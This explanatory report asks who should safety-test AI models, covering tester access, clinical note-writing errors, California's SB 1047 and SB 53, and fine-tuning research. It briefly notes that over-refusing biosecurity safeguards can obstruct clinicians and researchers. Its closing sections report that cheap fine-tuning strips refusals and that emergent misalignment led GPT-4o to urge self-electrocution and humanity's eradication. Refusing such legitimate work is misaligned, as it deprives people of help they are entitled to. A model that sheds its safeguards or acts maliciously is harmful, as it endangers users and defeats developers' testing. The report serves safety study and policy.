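# Who is best placed to test an AI model for safety: its original developer or those who modify and deploy it

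## Who trains, changes and runs a model, and what each can test

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are large neural networks that can write, summarise, translate and program. Other companies adapt them to more specialised jobs, so several organisations are often involved in a single product. One trains the model, another may retrain it for a particular trade, and a third may sell the result to the public. Safety analysis means finding out what harm the model or the product could do, by testing it before release and observing it afterwards. Each organisation knows and controls things that the others don't, so it is not obvious who should do which part of this work.

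### From general model to doctor's note

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' notes. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the record, which the doctor checks and signs. The company adapts a general language model to the clinic rather than training its own.

The original developer is the organisation that trains the general model from scratch and first releases it. The developer chooses the training data, pays for the training compute (the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) and usually publishes a model card, which describes the model's uses, limits and test results.

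A downstream modifier is anyone who changes another organisation's model, most often by fine-tuning it. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning continues that adjustment on a finished model, usually with far less data. The notes company might use several thousand transcripts, each paired with a note that a doctor approved, to bring the model's drafts closer to the layout and vocabulary of the approved notes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when the paper was written, many of them apparently modified copies of earlier ones. Even light fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident.

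The deployer is the organisation that puts a model, modified or not, into a product or service that people use. Here the notes company is also the deployer, since it sells the software as well as adapting the model. A hospital that built a summary tool for its own staff would be a deployer too.

Modifying and deploying a model overlap. Williams and colleagues also count as modification any software that a company wraps around a model to structure its work, so by their definition many deployers modify a model without changing its weights. One company can also fill several roles. OpenAI trains its GPT models and sells ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its users, so it controls both the model and the software around it and can see how people use the two together. But this is unusual. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used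 AI agents, which are products that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and found that almost all of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, mostly under another company's brand. One of the 30, HubSpot's Breeze, runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's business customers configure the agents themselves. Staufer and colleagues describe the result of such arrangements as a joint product in which the platform cannot foresee every use and the deployer cannot inspect the underlying model.

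### Four kinds of safety analysis

A capability test measures the most a model can do in a dangerous field, such as cyberattack or biology. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still be able to do so. A tester who mistakes refusal for inability could report a dangerous model as harmless. Capability testers therefore want a "helpful-only" version, one without refusal training, and they want the filters around the model switched off.

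*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that outside testers may get into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads answers, possibly from a helpful-only version of the model. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the model's internal workings. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. Information about the training data, such as how much hazardous biology got past the developer's filters, also helps a tester decide where to probe.

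All this takes specialists, computing power and time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, but the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code's examples of adequate access include internal signals and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. A notes company that rents Claude like any other customer has no such access and can only send prompts to the public version, with every safeguard in place.

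A safeguard test checks whether the barriers to harmful use hold. Some of these barriers are refusals trained into the model. Others are separate from it, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model returns, or monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. The tester acts as an attacker, trying disguised requests and unusual phrasings until something gets through. This works better when the tester can see each filter's result separately from the model's answer, because otherwise the tester can't tell which barrier blocked a request. Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold such details, since a list of a filter's weak points would help a real attacker as much as a tester.

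A safeguard test result applies only to the setup that was tested. If the notes company fine-tunes the model afterwards, the refusals in its product will differ somewhat from those the original developer checked. If it runs downloaded weights on its own machines, the filters on the original developer's servers no longer apply.

Application tests examine the finished product with its own instructions, data, tools and users. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products that write doctors' notes, producing 565 notes. AI reviewers proposed thousands of possible errors, and 618 remained after other AI reviewers were told to refute each one wherever they defensibly could. At least one of these errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes, and many concerned allergies and medication. Two of the three products also recorded physical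 examinations for consultations held by telephone. In one call, the doctor says that an examination would normally follow but is impossible, yet the note has an examination section describing the patient's rash.

Catching that takes realistic consultations and someone who knows what a telephone call can and cannot contain, but it doesn't require access to the model's weights. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, judged separate samples of the errors and upheld 32 of 33. Deciding what counts as an error also takes professional knowledge. When the same model reviewed a sample of the candidate errors, it confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

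As outsiders, the study's testers had no patient records to give the products, whereas a hospital's installation would often supply them. If the invented names and dates that a record might have prevented are excluded, the rate falls to 24.8%. The testers also had no version number for any of the three products, so a later tester cannot know whether the software is still the same.

Other parties have run application tests too. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included several people at the notes company Tortus AI, sets out a scheme for classifying errors in summaries and judging the clinical harm each could do. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had GPT-4, now an old model, summarise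 a random sample of 100 visits to the university's own emergency department, and 42% of the summaries contained invented information. Downstream modifiers also run such tests. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, researchers who had adapted open models to reports on stroke procedures found invented details at rates of 23 to 25%. Nearly 45% of the inventions concerned which side of the body the blocked vessel was on, a category that someone who had never read such a report would be unlikely to think of.

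Monitoring after release catches faults that the tests missed. It requires access to real use, a channel for complaints and people who can recognise a fault. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, relays reports of such errors from the patients' body Healthwatch England. At the time, 27 of these products were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. The original developer and the companies that deploy its model tend to see different evidence. An original developer that runs the model on its own servers may notice one pattern of abuse across hundreds of customers. But if a doctor corrects a drug name in the notes company's software, the original developer would probably never see the correction.

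### Servers and downloads

How much each party can do depends heavily on how the original developer releases the model. In a closed release, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The notes company's software sends a transcript to the model through an internet connection called an API and gets a summary back. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through the API, so a customer can modify a model without having its weights. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run or change them.

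| | Closed model on the original developer's servers | Open weights on a hosting company's servers | Open weights on the deployer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the weights | The original developer, and testers it admits | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them |
| Who can watch use | The original developer; the deployer within its own product | The hosting company; the deployer within its own product | The deployer |
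| Who can withdraw the model | The original developer, for everyone | The hosting company, for its own customers | The deployer, for its own product |
| Who can put a repair into service | The original developer, for everyone at once | The hosting company or the deployer, if it chooses to | The deployer, if it chooses to |

With open weights, the notes company can keep patients' data on the hospital's premises, and engineers can examine the model directly. Williams and colleagues think a modifier with the weights may be better equipped to find and fix problems caused by its own changes than one that fine-tunes through an API.

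In exchange, the original developer gives up much of its control over the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, note that many standard precautions assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll a release back. A developer that publishes the weights loses those powers and cannot reverse the decision, whereas one that keeps a model closed can still open it later. It can publish a corrected version, but this helps only users who choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible, and describes the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

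Two events from the summer of 2026 show how publishing a model's weights limits its developer's control. In June the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone, Fast Company Middle East reports. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. No order to Moonshot could now recall copies that others have downloaded. Anthropic acted because of a government demand, not a failed test, so its withdrawal shows that it had the power to act but is little evidence of how well anyone tests. The withdrawal also shows a risk of closed models, since every business that relied on these two lost access at once.

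The difference between open and closed models is less sharp than the labels suggest. Many organisations would struggle to run the largest open models because the hardware is expensive, so they may use a hosting company instead. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, points out that the host can monitor use and enforce its terms, much as a closed model's developer can. The host may be unable to monitor copies that people download and run themselves. Tse and colleagues concede that even a closed model's provider, which controls every request, has only a narrow view of what its customers' products are for. For example, it may be unable to tell whether consultation transcripts come from a hospital, a training course or a researcher working with actors.

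### What "best placed" means

The party best placed to test a model could be the one that has the necessary information, can run the test, can act on the result, or has a reason to look for problems. These may well be different parties. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, proposed that regulators assign duties by transparency, incentives, efficacy and accountability, which overlap with much of this list.

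The original developer knows what went into the training data and what its internal tests found. The notes company knows its customers, the instructions it gives the model and the changes it made. According to Williams and colleagues, a modifier may degrade a safeguard without realising it because it knows little about how the developer built the model, and the developer cannot predict every change that others will make.

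An organization that knows what to test may lack the means to test it. A hospital may have thousands of suitable records but no staff to compare them with the software's summaries, and a university laboratory with the right biologists may not have a helpful-only version of the model to give them. So it makes sense to ask separately who has the access, people, computing power and time to run the test. Outsiders can sometimes run it too, as Fox and colleagues did when they tested three products from the customer's side.

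The parties also differ in how they can act on a test result. If the software records examinations that never happened, the notes company can rewrite its instructions, fine-tune again or add an automatic check that blocks the examination section in notes of telephone calls. If the tendency comes from the general model, every other product built on that model may share it, and the notes company can fix only its own. Brown argues that companies further down the supply chain need a way to report such problems back to the supplier best able to fix them. If the model's weights are open, even that supplier can only offer a fix and cannot make others adopt it. The hospital can stop using the software, but that protects only its own patients.

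Finally, companies have reasons both to test and to avoid testing. The notes company loses customers if doctors stop trusting its drafts, and a scandal in one product can damage the original developer behind it. The law may also impose duties. But tests cost money and delay launches, and a bad result is awkward for whoever commissioned it. Fox and colleagues point out that vendors benefit from good scores in the evaluations they publish of their own products. Academic researchers have different incentives, but they have not filled the gap in testing either. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this field, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation. All 30 validated their results internally, but only two used data from outside institutions and only one analysed the risk to patients.

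Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them. Their index relies on public information, so some of the companies may have run tests without publishing the results. A customer choosing between two of those 25 agents cannot tell which company ran tests.

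## California's SB 1047 and the arguments for and against relying on the original developer

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the original developer of a very large AI model responsible for much of what other people might do to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, so it never took effect. But during the debate over the bill, both sides argued in some detail about who should test a model that other people will modify.

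### How the bill treated modified copies

SB 1047, introduced by the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, covered only extreme harms, not problems such as errors in a doctor's notes. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) defines a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also includes similar damage caused by a model acting with little supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable gravity. It excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

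A company could become a "developer" under the bill by training a "covered model", using more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It could also become one by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. A company that did less than this to someone else's model had no testing duties. Its version was meant to count as a "covered model derivative", which the original developer's precautions had to cover. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives.

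SB 1047 would have required the original developer to write a safety protocol before training began, with a procedure for testing both the model and its derivatives. The protocol had to explain how the tests accounted for "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, new tools or data, and the removal of safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing such harm, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

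The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability to customers in exchange for access. But the developer would have had to report incidents and maintain the ability to shut down the model only for copies it controlled. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do with them, but would not have needed the ability to shut down their copies.

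The point at which responsibility passed from the original developer to a modifier changed as the bill moved through the legislature. An early version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning. By June the draft transferred responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the original developer would then have to vouch for its model even after others had fine-tuned it with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. They doubted that this was possible. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Yet OpenAI's own guidance was that a model's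 behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount. The staff backed the bill anyway, with an amendment that let a regulator revise the thresholds from 2027.

Wiener told the newsletter Transformer that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned, and amendments in August set the threshold for significant fine-tuning at $10 million. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains the changes. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and no agency could lower that figure. The developer's duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety became a duty of "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. If a malicious user modified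 a model, the original developer would be liable for the result only if its model had materially helped. It would not be liable if the user could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch.

The $10 million threshold is a reasonable guide to which modifiers can afford a testing team, but a poor guide to which modifications are dangerous, because removing a model's refusals can cost very little. The bill's final wording also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million while using less than 3 × 10^25 operations, which excludes the cheap modifications that most of the argument was about. The separate duty to assess post-training modifications would probably have covered them.

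### The veto

The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that the state should leave the subject to Washington. But he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how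 AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's point about settings is relevant to who should test a model, because the deployer knows the setting and the original developer often doesn't. His point about small models concerns only which models need testing. He did not mention fine-tuning or modified copies.

### The case for the original developer

Much of the case for relying on the original developer predates the bill. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable, many respondents discussed which companies in the value chain should be responsible for what. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) reports good reasons to place responsibility on the developers of AI systems: they make the critical early decisions, have "privileged knowledge" and may be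 best placed to manage certain risks. That knowledge covers the training data and what earlier versions could do.

The original developer is also more likely to have the means to test a model. The Assembly committee's analysis called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because they fell only on companies that could spend $100 million on computing power for one model and broadly matched procedures these companies already claimed to follow. Few modifiers have that much money or claim to follow such procedures. The notes company from the previous section could hire a clinician to check its summaries, but it would have no reason to employ virologists.

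The developer also has the model before anyone else, so it can look for dangers before anyone outside is exposed to them. The committee's analysis quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation will almost certainly come too late if it waits for concrete harm. The warning applies most strongly to open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

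A single test can also serve every product built on the model. SB 1047 applied this logic to its filing rules, under which a developer that had filed a compliance statement for a model did not need to file another for each derivative. If a general model can explain how to make a nerve agent, thousands of products built on it very likely can too, and it would be wasteful for each deployer to discover this separately. However, a single test avoids duplicate work only for properties that survive modification, and a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests may not survive it.

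The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, told NTIA that testing a system under the terms of its intended deployment was insufficient, and that testers should have fine-tuning and other generally available tools. In other words, the original developer, or an outsider it gives access to, should modify the model as a hostile modifier would and test the result. SB 1047's requirement to assess post-training modifications was similar.

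The case for relying on the original developer is weakest on motive. The committee's analysis opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The bill tried to counter these incentives with audits, test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, whistleblower protection and civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for later violations. The August amendments weakened the penalties by limiting them to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A developer that tested carelessly without causing either would not have paid one, although the attorney general could still have sought a court order.

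### What the bill's opponents replied

Original developers were on both sides of the dispute. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The most detailed objections came from organisations that publish open models and from investors in startups that use them.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 8 that the bill asked developers to certify outcomes that would be "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". They objected in particular to requiring developers to specify tests and results that would be sufficient to rule out unreasonable risk from derivatives. This is a good objection about who is able to test, because a developer can try out the changes it expects but not a dataset it has never seen or a technique that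 someone will invent next year. A modifier knows exactly what it changed. However, the letter preceded the switch to "reasonable care", and the final text would have required a developer to make a serious attempt, not to guarantee the outcome.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that developers and auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use. Democrats on the House Science Committee made much the same complaint to the speaker of California's Assembly, describing the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations as significantly underdeveloped. This complaint does not help decide whether developers or modifiers should do the testing, because a modifier would have the same poor benchmarks and usually fewer people who could improve them.

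Other opponents argued that harm depends on use. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that regulation of technology usually begins when a product reaches consumers, and that a law aimed at developers would hamper research that might never lead to a product. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, compared a general model to an electric motor and wanted the law to regulate what people build with it. Jeremy Howard of the research company Answer.AI distinguished releasing a model from deploying it in a system, and argued for regulating deployment. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on operators, meaning deployers, because they make "the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society".

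This argument is persuasive for ordinary products, and it applies to testing. Nobody at OpenAI can check whether a hospital's summaries record examinations that never took place. The argument is weaker for the harms in SB 1047. A person who downloads a model to plan a cyberattack on a power grid is in some sense its deployer, but will not test it for safety. Only the original developer, or someone working with the model at about the same time, can find out beforehand how much it would help with such an attack.

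The most heated objection was that liability for other people's changes to a model would end open releases. Meta trained its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and bomb-making, but it probably could not stop someone from downloading a copy and fine-tuning it to remove the refusals. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* concluded that the only way to comply might be to withhold the weights, and noted that some of the bill's supporters thought it should work this way. Startups feared that Meta would close its models and leave nothing for companies that could not afford to train their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) called the bill's approach to liability incompatible with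 open-source software. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face argued by analogy that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

These arguments about who should be liable may be right, but they don't show that Meta was badly placed to test Llama. Meta could itself fine-tune the refusals out of the model and see what it would then do, whether or not the law made Meta liable for others who did the same. The word processor analogy has the same limit, because the maker can't control what customers write but can find out what the program can do.

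Liability affects testing indirectly. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face pointed out that researchers and regulators can examine open models more easily than closed ones, so a rule that deterred developers from publishing weights would also prevent some people from looking for faults.

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. This appears to be a misreading, because the definition of a derivative widened the original developer's duties and gave none to the person who made the derivative. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the final version did not apply to anyone below the $100 million and $10 million thresholds unless they rented out very large computing clusters.

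### Whether safety is a property of the model

A few months before most of these letters, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published a more careful version of the idea that harm depends on use. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without first specifying where and how people will use it. They focus mainly on misuse. A model receives a request without the situation around it, and an attacker can leave out the incriminating part, so making the model itself "safe" will both miss harmful uses and block innocent ones. They also thought policymakers had settled on 10^26 operations, the figure in SB 1047, "rather arbitrarily".

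They allow for exceptions. Sexual imagery of children is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse, and that it makes sense to study models directly to understand the harm from bad legal or medical advice.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that safety is *sometimes* a model property, meaning that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Deciding where each measure belongs takes skill, and a blanket rule against model-level measures does not help.

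Phishing emails are the strongest example for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Suppose someone asks a model to write to a named colleague about an urgent project deadline and ask them to open the attachment. Any malicious content would be in the attachment, which the model never sees. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the only way to make a model reliably refuse such requests is to make it refuse to write emails. An original developer that tests for this will find that its model writes good emails, but can do little with the result. The email provider can scan the attachment and block known malicious links. Whoever hosts the model can also notice when one account has asked for several hundred such messages, which is much better evidence of phishing than any single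 request.

Even here, a model's developer has something to test. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to find out whether AI can now automate a whole attack, from gathering information on social media to taking over an account and hiding the traces, so that defenders get early warning. That requires testing the model with tools attached, which an email provider is unlikely to do for every new release.

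On bioweapons, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that the difficult parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions along the way would look like ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping a terrorist.

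RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes part of this. It questions whether hands-on, unwritten skill is as much of a barrier as safety assessments assume, and reports that three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate instructions in the paper's dialogues with them. If the paper is right, a model's help with practical steps is itself a danger, and a tester can measure that help without knowing who will eventually ask for it.

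Developers have since acted at both levels. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes models trained to give the general public high-level explanations but withhold detailed steps and laboratory troubleshooting. It also describes separate monitors that block suspicious exchanges and can pass them to human reviewers. As Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, such safeguards have a drawback. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that a model that refuses whenever in doubt can obstruct clinicians, students and legitimate researchers.

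The model lacks context both when it is asked virology questions and when it is asked to write emails, but the consequences of a mistake differ. Refusing some legitimate virology questions may be worth it to avoid a small chance of helping to cause a mass-casualty attack, whereas refusing to write emails plainly isn't worth it. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying this in a correction to their essay, where they accept that refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, although the model cannot tell which images the subject consented to. They and O'Keefe therefore disagree rather little, at least about what a developer should do. This reasoning also supports asking the original developer to run the biology test, since someone has to measure how much the model helps before anyone can decide how much it should refuse.

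The developer may not run that test well. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have a good reason to look for embarrassing answers, because they can train the model not to give them. Companies have much less reason to build the most powerful attack they can, since success would mean admitting that they were releasing a model people could use for attacks, with no way to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor write, "It is much better for them to not find out in the first place." They criticise an OpenAI study of biological threats for comparing a language model with the internet as a source of information without examining whether AI could help someone acquire a laboratory, reagents and equipment. They would prefer third parties to lead such tests, but warn that outsiders have their own interests. Until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on AI and bioweapons had come from groups funded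 by a few effective altruism organisations.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California tried again the following year with SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as much narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. A developer that passes the compute threshold and has annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model it releases. Developers that pass only the compute threshold have lighter reporting duties. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

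SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but counts later work towards it, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. The law covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so it does not cover a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model. SB 53 has no equivalent of the $10 million handover. It also does not expressly require the original developer to test for changes that others might make, so nobody may be required to test a cheap modification that removes a model's refusals.

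Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as essentially a federal version of the two state laws.

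## Experiments in which small changes had large effects on safety

SB 53 imposes no duties on a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model. This matters because the original developer's test results may not hold after the fine-tuning. Since 2023, researchers have checked this by asking a model the same questions before and after a modification. The answers often changed a good deal, even when the modification had no harmful purpose.

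### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In one of the first such experiments, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describes training both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a language model to discuss images. Each model went through the data once.

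To measure refusals, they collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that received a 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
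| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. Qi and colleagues kept each dataset's system prompt the same before and after fine-tuning, so the increases come from the fine-tuning.

The researchers suggest two possible causes for the loss of refusals. The model may forget some of its earlier safety training as it learns new material, or training it to be helpful may work against its training to refuse. When they fine-tuned the Llama model on Alpaca with larger adjustments at each step, or with fewer examples per step, it generally refused fewer harmful requests. Two companies could therefore fine-tune the same model on the same data and end up with models that differ in safety.

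Adding between 250 and 1,000 examples of refusals to the Alpaca dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals can do it much more thoroughly, and doing this to GPT-3.5 Turbo cost Qi and colleagues less than $0.20.

Other researchers have reproduced the accidental effect in several families of open-weight models, according to *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for checking and repairing fine-tuned models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. It also points out that filters for toxic training data cannot prevent this, because the data contains nothing toxic. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API and screens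 customers' uploads would have no reason to reject such a dataset.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites answers in which it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. The model in Qi and colleagues' experiment had become more willing to help with harmful requests, whereas this one sometimes gave malicious answers to innocent questions.

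Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither produced the effect. The educational version is the more informative control because the code was still insecure. It suggests that the model that showed the effect had learned something about the kind of assistant that would give flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

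Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same thing outside programming in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it malicious on unrelated questions, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers, which a modifier is more likely to overlook, had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. With health advice, the effect appeared when a quarter of the answers were wrong, but with code it took three quarters.

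Reported rates of misaligned answers after fine-tuning vary widely. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to about 27%, 35% and 27% of questions outside those subjects. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reported much lower rates, 5.9% after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, but neither of those datasets contained anything malicious. The two papers also used different questions, so little can be concluded from the gap between their figures.

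Domingues and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on the same 13 datasets with the same settings. They tested each fine-tuned model for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using questions outside the subject of the training data. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001, and a model's size had no clear relationship with its score. The method may explain some of these differences. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been errors rather than misbehaviour, and the fine-tuning technique may have left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Even so, a modifier who had safely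 fine-tuned one model would be unwise to assume that the same data was safe for another.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. These results are more encouraging than Qi and colleagues' and show that fine-tuning on harmless data does not always make a model less safe.

### Why narrow training might spread

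The leading explanation is that the model adopts a different character. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains and cynics. If it is then trained to give thousands of bad answers, the easiest adjustment may be to behave more like a speaker who would give them, and so to adopt that speaker's other habits as well.

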